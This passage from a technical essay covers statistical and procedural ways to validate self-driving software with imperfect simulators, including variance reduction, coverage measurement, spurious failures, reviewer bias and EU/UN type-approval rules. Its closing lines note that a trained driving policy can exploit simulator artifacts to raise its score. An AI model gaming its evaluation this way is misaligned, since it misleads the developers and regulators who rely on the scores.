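(Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulation, the variance falls by 81%. With a correlation of 0.3 it falls by 9%.

For pass/fail results, the best β is the real failure rate among simulated failures minus the real failure rate among simulated passes, or r − m, leaving aside a factor that approaches 1 as k grows. With this value, the control-variate estimate becomes m + (r − m) × s, which is the decomposition rearranged. In effect, the method counts each simulated failure as the fraction of a real failure that it represents.

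When failures are rare, the squared correlation ρ² is approximately the reproduction rate multiplied by the share of real failures that the simulator catches. If a quarter of the simulated failures are genuine and the simulator catches every real failure, the variance can fall by at most 25%. If the simulator instead misses three quarters of the real failures, the limit is about 6%.

Prediction-powered inference has nearly the same structure. It is a general statistical method for combining many model predictions with a few trusted measurements. In one application, a vision model labels a huge number of galaxy images and people label a few of them to correct its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots, with simulation in place of the vision model:

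estimate = average simulated result over all scenarios + average of (real − simulated) over the scenarios tested both ways

This is the control-variate formula with β equal to 1, except that the first average also includes the paired scenarios. Badithela and colleagues choose the scenarios for real trials uniformly at random, which is inefficient when failures are rare. In the example with 40 simulated failures in 100,000 scenarios, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about one of them. The table compares the standard errors for a real failure rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming the simulator misses no failures.

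| How the tester uses about 3,000 reference tests | Standard error per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random scenarios, no simulation | 1.8 |
| Random scenarios, simulation with β = 1 | 3.2 |
| Random scenarios, simulation with β = 0.25 | 1.6 |
| All 40 simulated failures and a random sample of passes | 0.3 |

Giving full weight to a simulator with many spurious failures makes the estimate worse than ignoring the simulator. Choosing β well helps slightly, but choosing which scenarios to audit helps far more. The prediction-powered formula still works with unequal audit probabilities if the tester divides each difference between the real and simulated result by that scenario's audit probability π, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of scenarios.

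### Measured gains

In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues reconstructed recorded drives in an internal NVIDIA simulator and compared the simulated results with the real ones under the same driving policy. At intersections, they had 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulations. Simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulations reduced the variance of the estimated mean distance by 82.9%. A plain average would have needed 807 real drives to be equally precise.

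When the correlation is low, they first train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scenario. This helped in nuPlan, where they used open-loop results to estimate closed-loop ones. It helped less with a four-legged robot. The network raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but training it used up 50 of the 200 real trials, and the variance fell by only 6%.

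*X4Val*, a follow-up by Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), removes the need to test the same scenario twice. A network learns to predict the result from a scenario's camera image and the car's motion, using data from other places or earlier policies. The estimate adds the network's average prediction to its average error on real results that it didn't see in training. Even a badly biased network doesn't bias the estimate, because the average error corrects for that bias.

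| Experiment | Reduction in variance | Equivalent increase in expensive tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Val*, distance to other vehicles at intersections | 82.9% | 5.8 times |
| *Sim2Val*, distance to other vehicles on curvy roads | 69.5% | 3.3 times |
| *Sim2Val*, closed-loop results in nuPlan | up to 35% | up to 1.5 times |
| *X4Val*, new policy with data from five older ones | 38.4% | 1.6 times |
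| *X4Val*, policy from the US tested on German roads | 15–20% | 1.2 to 1.25 times |
| *Sim2Val*, four-legged robot without the network | 0.3% | 1.003 times |

A confidence interval's width scales with the square root of the variance, so the 38.4% reduction in variance makes the interval only about 22% narrower.

Badithela and colleagues report needing 20% to 25% fewer real trials for robot arms. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. A hedged version of their method computes a second interval from the real trials alone, so that a poor simulator can't widen the final interval by much.

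None of the driving experiments estimated a crash rate. The German experiment measured how far the planned path was from the recorded one after three seconds, and the experiment with older policies used closed-loop simulation as a stand-in for reality. Average distances are much easier to predict than crashes, so a simulator could have a correlation of 0.995 for average distances and still miss most crashes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val* that estimates of averages may not capture rare, severe outcomes.

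Rare failures also make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 real tests contain no failures. If the tester estimates β from tests with no failures, the estimates of β and the failure rate are both zero, and so is the standard error of the rate. Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem by using intervals that are valid for any sample size and require only that results lie within known limits. With no failures in 3,000 tests, a valid interval must still extend up to a failure rate of roughly 1 in 1,000.

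### Making the simulated rate match a real one

Another approach is to adjust the simulator until it produces a realistic rate. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if its estimated failure rate is close enough to the real-world estimate, with high enough confidence. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test allows a difference of 2 percentage points, but the simulator fails because the confidence that the difference is within that limit is too low. After an improvement, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes. A further 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

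That interval describes the simulator's failure rate. The 500 real scenarios alone are consistent with a failure rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the acceptance test allowed a difference far wider than the final interval. Zhao and colleagues note that the small real sample may be unrepresentative and that trust in the simulator needs other evidence, such as the quality of its physical models. Repeatedly adjusting a simulator against the same 500 scenarios can also overfit it to them.

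Zhao and colleagues also point out that the simulated and real failure rates can be equal even when the failures are different. If the simulator in the earlier example reported 40 failures, of which 10 were genuine, and missed 30 other genuine failures, its failure rate would equal the real one. A software update that fixed the 30 missed failures would reduce the real rate by three quarters but leave the simulated rate unchanged.

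*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) calibrates the simulated traffic instead. Its simulated drivers make human errors with certain probabilities, and the method adjusts these probabilities until each type of crash occurs as often as in real statistics. It assumes that the rate of crashes caused by an error is proportional to the error's probability.

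An artifact would violate that assumption. Suppose rear-end crashes should occur twice per million kilometers, but the simulator produces four, two from distracted drivers and two from an artifact. Halving the probability of distraction leaves three crashes, so the calibration reduces that probability again. If this continues, the total approaches the correct value of two, but every remaining crash comes from the artifact. Auditing a sample of the simulated crashes before calibration would prevent this.

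### The need for a representative reference test

Every correction above assumes that the trusted results are right and come from a representative sample of scenarios, and no formula can guarantee either. If the reference test is a second simulator, the corrected figure estimates the failure rate in that simulator. Adding more runs does not remove an error that both simulators share.

Real tests have a different weakness in their choice of scenarios. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues assume that all samples come from the conditions the car will face, but they note that developers often collect data on interesting or dangerous situations. *X4Val* can learn from other regions and older policies, but it still requires the scenarios in the estimate itself to come from where the car will operate. A test track alone can't meet this requirement, because its equipment can stage only some of the scenarios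 that occur on a road.

Suppose a company can test on public roads only in dry weather and finds that 25% of its simulated failures reproduce there. That figure may be wrong for rain, where the simulator's tire and sensor models are probably less accurate. If rain makes up 15% of the planned driving, the company can estimate a failure rate for the other 85%. It must then either run reference tests in the rain or exclude rain from its claim.

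## Measuring coverage when some failures are spurious

A test campaign can find few failures because it never tried the situations in which the car fails. Testers therefore also report coverage, the share of some set of situations or failures that the tests have reached. Three measures of coverage are common.

| Measure | What the tester counts | What testers take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter cells tested | Combinations of parameter intervals with at least one run | The search has left no large region untried |
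| Scenario types tested | Types on a list, such as cut-ins, with at least one run | The tests include every kind of situation on the list |
| Known failure clusters found | Groups of similar failures that the search reached | The search has found most of the ways in which the system fails |

All three depend on the total the tester divides by. Ten parameters with ten intervals each give 10 billion cells, so testers often count combinations of two parameters instead. This gives 45 pairs with 100 cells each, or 4,500 cells. For scenario types, the total comes from a list, such as the 24 critical highway scenarios in the ISO 34502 standard. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) studies four of these, or 17%.

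Nobody knows the full set of failure clusters, so researchers usually measure coverage against the pooled failures from every method they compare, as Sorokin and colleagues did for *SimFusion*. A score of 100% then means only that the other methods found no additional clusters.

Another way to estimate the total is to search exhaustively. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a program that restarts a CARLA drive a few seconds before a near miss and alters the nearest road user. Naziri and Stocco compared it with a search that does the same at every second of every drive, which took about 43 days of computing. With 10-second segments, Foresee found 94 collisions and the exhaustive search found 233, so they put Foresee's coverage at 40%. CARLA's artifacts could inflate both counts. Naziri and Stocco removed one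 kind, collisions between vehicles placed on the road and invisible objects on CARLA's map, by placing the vehicles slightly above the road and letting them drop.

### A diversity score from a testing competition

In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) describe a competition in which six programs designed virtual roads to make a simulated car leave its lane. To score the diversity of the failures, they described each one by four features: how many directions the road covers, its sharpest curve, how much the steering angle varied and how close the car drove to the edge of the lane. They divided each feature into ten intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. A program's score for a run was the number of cells its failures reached, divided by the number that all the programs together reached in all their runs.

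The cells seem to have been too small to group similar failures. On DAVE-2, the camera-based lane-keeping network, the programs found 73 failures, and judging by the published scores, these fell into about 70 cells. (The columns for the two driving systems appear to be swapped in the final table, because the scores match the failure counts only if the columns are exchanged.) On both systems, the programs rank in the same order by diversity as by number of failures. Biagiola and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the failures were quite diverse, but it could also arise if almost every failure counted as a new kind.

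The competition software rejected invalid roads, such as ones that cross themselves, but the paper describes no check that the failures were genuine. A spurious failure in an empty cell would have counted as much as a genuine one.

The 2024 edition still judged the diversity of failures (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024, *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*). In 2025 the self-driving track turned to regression testing, rerunning existing tests after a software change. At a related competition that year, five tools had to select the tests most likely to fail (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025, *ICST Tool Competition 2025*). Birchler and colleagues measured diversity by the mean curvature of the selected roads and found no clear difference between the tools. A mean is a poor measure of variety, because ten identical roads with a curvature of 0.04 get the same score as five straight roads and five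 with a curvature of 0.08.

In the latest editions, tools must choose which tests to run first, as described in *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) and *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026).

### Four ways that simulator errors distort coverage

**A high-scoring artifact draws a search's runs away from other scenarios.** *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a simpler version of this problem, in which a tester picks 100 events from a fixed pool of 1,219 from a traffic simulator. The paper labeled 230 of the 1,219 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous events and 690 as artifacts.

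| How the tester picks 100 events | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artifacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.24 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| Most new coverage | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Picking by risk avoided the artifacts because they were all hard-braking events, judging by the counts, and collisions had higher risk scores. The same method yielded 25 artifacts or invalid events from an artificial pool that included dangerous-looking artifacts, and 67 when Cui and colleagues raised the share of misleading events to 55%. Artifacts therefore take up the budget only if they score at least as high as genuine failures.

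The WM-Cov rule weighs risk, realism and new coverage, and subtracts a penalty for events that look like artifacts. Its zero in the table shows that a tester who has already identified the artifacts can avoid them without giving up much coverage, but it gives little information about artifacts that nobody has identified. The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 141 events, only 41% of the initial labels matched the reviewed ones. The disagreements were mainly about duplicates, though, and the labels for artifacts matched.

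**Diversity rewards can favor artifacts.** Suppose genuine failures can fill only 40 of the 100 cells on a feature map, while a physics error can produce failures in any cell. Once the search has filled 35 of the 40, 65 cells remain empty, and only artifacts can fill 60 of them. A reward for new cells then pushes the search toward the physics error. Similarly, in adaptive stress testing, the search could earn the diversity reward by finding new ways of walking into a stopped car.

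The *WM-Cov* results support only the weaker claim that a diversity rule doesn't reliably avoid artifacts. Picking for new coverage took 58 artifacts or invalid events, about as many as we would expect from a pool in which 57% of the events are artifacts. In the artificial pool it took 2, while random picking took 7, so a diversity rule doesn't always prefer artifacts. The preference is most likely when the features include quantities that errors can push to impossible values, such as acceleration. A tester can limit the map to physically possible values and withhold the diversity reward until a run has passed the automatic checks.

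**Truncated runs leave part of the scenario untested.** Suppose a pedestrian is due to start crossing 40 seconds into a drive, but the car hits an invisible object after 12 seconds and the run ends. The run's parameters include the pedestrian's speed, so the tester marks the cell for that speed as covered, although the pedestrian never moved. A genuine crash after 12 seconds would also leave the crossing untested.

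Incomplete runs can be common even without a crash. Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs in DriveArena, a simulator that generates its camera images with a neural network, and only 304 were complete. The share of complete runs fell from 97% for 5-second runs to 72% for 7.5-second runs. In one group of 15 runs, the planner never responded, so those runs contain no evidence about its driving.

To avoid counting such runs, the tester can mark a cell as covered only if the run reached the event the parameters describe. To test the part a run didn't reach, the tester can start a new run shortly before that event, as Foresee does before near misses. Naziri and Stocco found that very short segments often produce invalid simulations, so the new run needs a few seconds of lead time.

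When testers decide that a failure is spurious, they usually remove it from the list of defects but may leave its cell marked as tested. A spurious failure is neither a valid failure nor a valid pass, so the tester should mark the cell as untested unless another run there gave a valid result.

Cui and colleagues keep separate figures for the conditions a tester requested, those that occurred and those with valid evidence. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night but the simulator produces daytime traffic with no pedestrians, the request doesn't count as covered.

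### A grid of 1,000 cells

Suppose a tester divides each of the three parameters of the emergency-braking search (car speed, pedestrian distance and pedestrian speed) into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. The search makes 5,000 runs and reaches 920 cells, so the tester reports 92% coverage. An audit of the runs then gives the following counts.

| What happened in the cell | Cells |
|---|---|
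| The search never ran it | 80 |
| Every run ended before the pedestrian started to cross | 130 |
| The pedestrian crossed in some runs, but all of those ended in spurious failures | 150 |
| At least one run reached the crossing and gave a valid result | 640 |

Coverage is therefore 64%, and 280 of the 920 cells that counted as tested have no valid result. If the search made 2,250 runs in the 150 cells with only spurious failures, it used 45% of its budget there. Those cells averaged 15 runs each, while the other 770 cells it reached averaged fewer than four.

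The missing cells are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a search concentrates on dangerous combinations. Suppose the 200 most dangerous cells, those with high speeds and short distances, all had runs, but only 50 had a valid result. Coverage is then 25% in those cells and 74% in the other 800. The tester should report both figures, because the overall 64% doesn't show how low coverage is in the dangerous cells, where it matters most.

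Even a valid result covers only one point in its cell. If the car would fail in 10% of the situations within a cell, four random runs there have a 66% chance of finding no failure. Cell coverage is therefore a record of where the tester has looked and doesn't establish that the car is safe there.

### Grouping failures into clusters

Clustering has the same problem if it includes spurious failures. For example, two searches might together find 12 clusters, 5 of which contain only spurious failures.

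| | Reported coverage | Coverage of genuine clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Search A | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Search B | 7 of 12 (58%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Search A looks better because it found all five spurious clusters, while search B found only one. Removing them reverses the ranking.

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk and colleagues trained an attacking vehicle in HighwayEnv, a simple 2D simulator, and then searched for starting positions and speeds that would make its attacks cause more crashes. They removed invalid failures before clustering the rest.

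1. They discard a crash if the attacker cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind.
2. They compare the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps and remove near-duplicates.
3. They convert each remaining crash into a sequence of events, such as "attacker cuts in, attacker brakes, collision". The difference between two crashes is the number of events they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other.
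4. They link each crash to the most similar ones, giving a link a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is that difference. An algorithm then looks for groups with many strong links inside and few to other groups.

This reduced about 200 failures per driving system to about 12 clusters. The number of clusters depends partly on the clustering settings, which Humeniuk and colleagues tuned to match about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. The rules in step 1 catch only unfair attacks, so a crash caused by wrong tire forces could still end up in a cluster.

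The choice of clustering algorithm affects what happens to such a crash. The algorithm in *Dynasto* puts every failure in a cluster, so engineers have no leftovers to inspect. Density-based algorithms leave unusual failures unassigned. These take time to inspect, but they are a good place to look for simulator artifacts. They can also include rare genuine failures, so a tester shouldn't discard them automatically.

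### Repairs that make a spurious test pass

A spurious failure that enters the regression suite can make the real car worse. Suppose a simulator error lets the car ahead brake at 14 meters per second squared, which real tires can't do, and the tested car hits it. Both cars were traveling at 25 meters per second. The tested car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7, so the gap it needs is

25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 7) − 25²/(2 × 14) = 35 meters

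If the car ahead brakes at a more realistic 8 meters per second squared, the same formula gives 18 meters. Engineers who want the test to pass may make the automated car brake whenever the gap falls below 35 meters. On a real highway, it will then brake needlessly each time someone merges 25 meters ahead, and the driver behind may hit it.

The test stays in the suite after the repair. If an engineer later removes the needless braking, the test fails again and the correction looks like a new defect. Coverage figures don't show this problem, because the cell counts as passed after the repair.

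In the 2025 competition for tools that select regression tests, Birchler and colleagues counted every failing simulated test as a fault. On average, 80% of the tests selected by the best tool failed, compared with 38% of those selected at random. A tool that had learned to predict simulator artifacts would also score well on this measure, but it would keep giving engineers tests whose failures are spurious.

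*WM-Cov*, *Dynasto* and the competitions evaluate tests and failures without repairing the driving system, so they provide no evidence of how often engineers make such repairs.

A few precautions make these repairs less likely and easier to undo. Engineers can keep unconfirmed failures in a separate test suite that doesn't block a software release. After any repair that makes the car more cautious, they can rerun a large set of ordinary drives and compare how often the car brakes hard per kilometer before and after. They should also keep the old version of the software so that they can rerun it on the tests that prompted repairs whenever the simulator is corrected. If the old version now passes one of those tests, the original failure was probably spurious, and the engineers can reconsider both the repair and the test.

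## Reporting simulated failures and passes as safety evidence

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a search found 60 failures, that 48 were simulator artifacts, and that engineers have fixed the other 12. The regulator can't judge this claim without knowing how the developer searched, why it dismissed the 48, and whether anyone checked the runs that passed. The developer's report has to include enough detail for an outsider to repeat part of the work.

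### What a report should contain

| Part of the report | What to record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact version and settings, known errors, and which of them remain unfixed | Rerun a failure and look for errors missing from the list |
| Search | Method, scoring function, oracle, number of runs, stopping rule, and abandoned searches | Judge how hard the developer looked |
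| Constraints | Every limit on other road users, with the crashes it excluded | Check whether a limit removed genuine failures |
| Failures | A verdict and a reason for each one | Challenge individual verdicts |
| Passes | How many the tester audited, how the tester chose them, and the results | Calculate how many failures the simulator may have missed |
| Trained policy | Its inputs, the traffic in training and in testing, the results of the policy audit, and the number of versions trained | See how much the test differed from the training |

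The report should include abandoned searches because results vary by chance. In the six *SimFusion* repetitions described earlier, a developer who reported only the mildest one would have reported half the average share of failing runs. The report should also include the number of trained versions, because the best simulated score out of 20 versions probably reflects luck or artifacts more than the score of a single version does.

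The entry for each failure should show which checks the tester ran. Here are three invented entries.

| | Failure 17 | Failure 42 | Failure 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Car hits a pedestrian | Car hits a barrier on a left turn | Car hits a cyclist at dusk |
| Reruns that fail | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trace | No violation | Wheels turn 8 degrees after a command for 20 | No violation |
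| Slightly changed scenarios that fail | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Runs in a second simulator that fail | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Could a careful driver avoid it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cause in the simulator | None found | Steering error; 0 of 10 fail after the fix | None found |
| Verdict | Genuine | Spurious | Unconfirmed |

Failures 42 and 55 both disappear in the second simulator, but the tester has found a cause only for failure 42. Without the row for the cause, a reader might agree to dismiss either one.

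### One-sided scrutiny

Developers have a strong reason to examine failures, because each genuine one means repair work and perhaps a delayed release. Passes create no such work, so nobody has to examine them.

Suppose 15 of the 60 failures are genuine. The reviewers correctly dismiss the 45 spurious ones but also wrongly dismiss three of the genuine ones, or a fifth, so they report 12.

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and accept a spurious failure, but engineers who try to repair the driving software will often discover the artifact and take the failure off the list. Nobody works on a dismissed failure, so a wrong dismissal usually goes uncorrected. If the team reviews the remaining failures again before each release and wrongly dismisses the same share of genuine ones each time, the 15 genuine failures shrink to 12, then about 10, then about 8.

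Missed failures among the unexamined passes lower the figure further. If the 60 failures came from 100,000 randomly sampled scenarios, and 20 of the 99,940 passes were missed failures, the car would really fail in 35 scenarios. The developer reports 12, about a third of the true number. As in the earlier rate calculation, removing spurious failures does not correct for missed ones.

The simulator can become more lenient in the same way, even if every verdict is correct. When reviewers trace a spurious failure to a simulator error, the team fixes the error. But an error that hides failures, such as tires with too much grip, leaves reviewers no failure to trace. After a year, the team may have fixed most of the errors that make the car look worse and few of those that make it look better.

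### Making the review fairer

The developer should set the criteria for judging failures before the search starts. For example, reviewers may call a failure spurious only if they can name a simulator error and correcting that error makes the failure disappear in at least nine of ten reruns. Suppose 40 of the 48 failures they wanted to dismiss meet these criteria. The other eight, including the three genuine ones, stay on the list as unconfirmed. The report then gives a range of 12 to 20 genuine failures, which includes the true number, 15. If the developer changes a criterion partway through, it should report the counts under both versions.

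Reviewers who didn't build the driving system should decide whether to confirm a simulated failure. They may know less about the simulator than the engineers who did, so those engineers can supply traces and explanations but shouldn't take part in the decision. If two reviewers disagree about a failure, it stays unconfirmed.

A developer can also measure how often reviewers dismiss genuine failures by mixing in some that a track test has already reproduced. If reviewers dismiss 4 of 20 such failures, the estimated error rate is 20%, and a count of 12 genuine failures is corrected to 12/0.8, or 15. With only 20 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 6% to 44%, so the corrected count could be from 13 to 21. Failures that reproduce on a track may also be easier to recognize as genuine than the rest, which would make the real error rate higher than the estimate.

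Reviewers should check passes as strictly as failures. Whenever they dismiss a failure because of a simulator error, they should search all the passes for the same error. Suppose they dismiss five failures because the simulated car didn't carry out its steering commands, and an automatic check finds the same fault in 400 passes. The team then can't count those passes as evidence either, unless it reruns them in the corrected simulator.

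An automatic check finds only errors that someone has already identified, so the team still needs the random audit of passes described earlier. Auditing 60 passes to match the 60 failures isn't enough, because even if all 60 were correct, almost 5,000 of the 99,940 passes could still be missed failures.

### What EU rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers type approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Type approval is the official permission that a vehicle model needs before sale. The regulation is in force, and Part 4 of its Annex III deals with the credibility of simulation. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for automated parking but left Part 4 unchanged.

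Part 4 requires the manufacturer to write a "simulation handbook". The table compares its requirements with the contents of a good report.

| Part of the report | Requirement in Part 4 |
|---|---|
| Simulator version | Store every version used for certification and trace each result to its version and setup |
| Repeatability | Make sure that models with random elements can be rerun with identical results |
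| Known errors | Document assumptions and limitations, and explore the inputs widely enough to find "unstable or unrealistic behaviour" |
| Agreement with reality | Compare simulated and real measurements, justify the tolerance, and add safety margins where uncertainty requires them |
| Search method and budget | Nothing specific |
| Verdicts on individual failures | Nothing specific |
| Audit of passes | Nothing specific, though the authority may run physical tests |
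| Inputs and traffic of a trained policy | Nothing specific |

These rules address simulator errors quite thoroughly. A manufacturer following them would have to look for many of the errors in a simulator inventory, including parameter combinations that produce faulty physics. It would also have to estimate numerical errors, such as those caused by the length of a time step, and identify which parameters affect the results most.

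But Part 4 assumes the manufacturer can establish the simulator's accuracy before using it. It doesn't mention failures found by search, or policies trained in the same simulator that later tests them. A simulator can agree with reality in every validation scenario and still contain a rare artifact that a search or a policy will find. The manufacturer also chooses the validation scenarios, although they have to cover as much as possible of the conditions in which it will use the simulator.

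One provision could apply to trained policies. It requires the manufacturer to consider how severe the consequences of an error would be and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system when deciding which simulation tools need a full assessment. A simulator that produces all of a policy's training data has about as much influence as a tool can have, so an authority could reasonably use this provision to demand a full assessment of it, although the text doesn't explicitly mention that use.

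Part 4 doesn't require independent reviewers either. The manufacturer has to explain why it trusts the people who validate and use the simulator, and the authority may not substitute its own judgment of their expertise for the manufacturer's.

### What United Nations rules will require

The UN rules developed from 2024 guidelines on safety requirements and test methods for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria".

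Neither text was binding on its own in late 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation falls under a different agreement, whose members include the United States and China. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each member is expected to start its own process for adopting such a regulation but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

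Two weeks before the vote, a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also let an assessor ask for more tests and vary the scenarios to check whether the manufacturer's evidence is representative. This comes close to an audit of passes, since a small change to a passing scenario can expose a failure that the original tests missed.

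However, the variations have to suit what the simulation tools can do, and a European Commission proposal posted on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually. If they use the manufacturer's simulator, an error that hid a failure in the original test will probably hide it again. An assessor who suspects missed failures therefore needs to test on a track, on a road or in an independent simulator.

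The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the global regulation lists virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety argument and monitoring after deployment. It mentions neither failures found by search nor policies trained in the test simulator. A short summary can omit details, so this omission is weaker evidence of a gap in the global regulation than the wording of Part 4 is of a gap in the EU rules.

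Regulators are already planning a second phase of the UN rules. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposes considering requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Japan notes that it is hard to reproduce these systems' behavior and to find the cause of an accident. Both problems would also make it harder to show that a policy exploits its simulator. According to a British paper on the same site, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provisions for assessing them. Until the rules change, a manufacturer can meet the EU's simulation requirements without reporting how many failures it dismissed.

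### Whether spurious failures err toward caution

A developer might reply that spurious failures are harmless because they make the car look more dangerous than it is. On this view, if the car meets the safety target in simulation even with those failures included, it should do better on the road.

Counting every simulated failure, including spurious ones, sometimes gives a cautious estimate of the failure rate. In the worked case, 60 failures in 100,000 random scenarios give a simulated rate of 6 per 10,000. If the target is 10 per 10,000, the developer could count all 60 without reviewing them for the estimate. The simulated rate is cautious as long as spurious failures outnumber real failures recorded as passes. Here 45 of the failures are spurious, so the rate is cautious if fewer than 45 of the 99,940 passes are really failures. Only an audit of passes can support that assumption.

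Once reviewers remove the 45 spurious failures from the count, the developer can't call the resulting estimate conservative on the grounds that simulators exaggerate danger. The extra caution came from those failures, and the count no longer includes them.

The reply has a more serious problem when people use the failures to improve the car. Suppose the team has time to investigate 20 failures before a release. A random 20 of the original 60 would include five genuine ones on average. If another simulator error adds 240 spurious failures, a random 20 of the 300 would include only one on average, with about a 35% chance of including none. The genuine failures are still on the list, but the team won't get to most of them. A search that uses its runs on a simulator error may not find them at all.

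Spurious failures can also make reviewers less careful. When 15 of 60 failures are genuine, a reviewer who dismisses them all without looking is right 75% of the time. When 15 of 300 are genuine, that reviewer is right 95% of the time, and each careful investigation is much less likely to find a genuine failure. Reviewers may reasonably spend less time on each one. If they then wrongly dismiss half of the genuine failures instead of a fifth, they will report seven or eight instead of 12. The spurious failures would then make the car look safer than it is, rather than more dangerous.

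The reply's premise is wrong for trained policies. When a policy exploits a simulator artifact, its score rises, so the error favors the developer.
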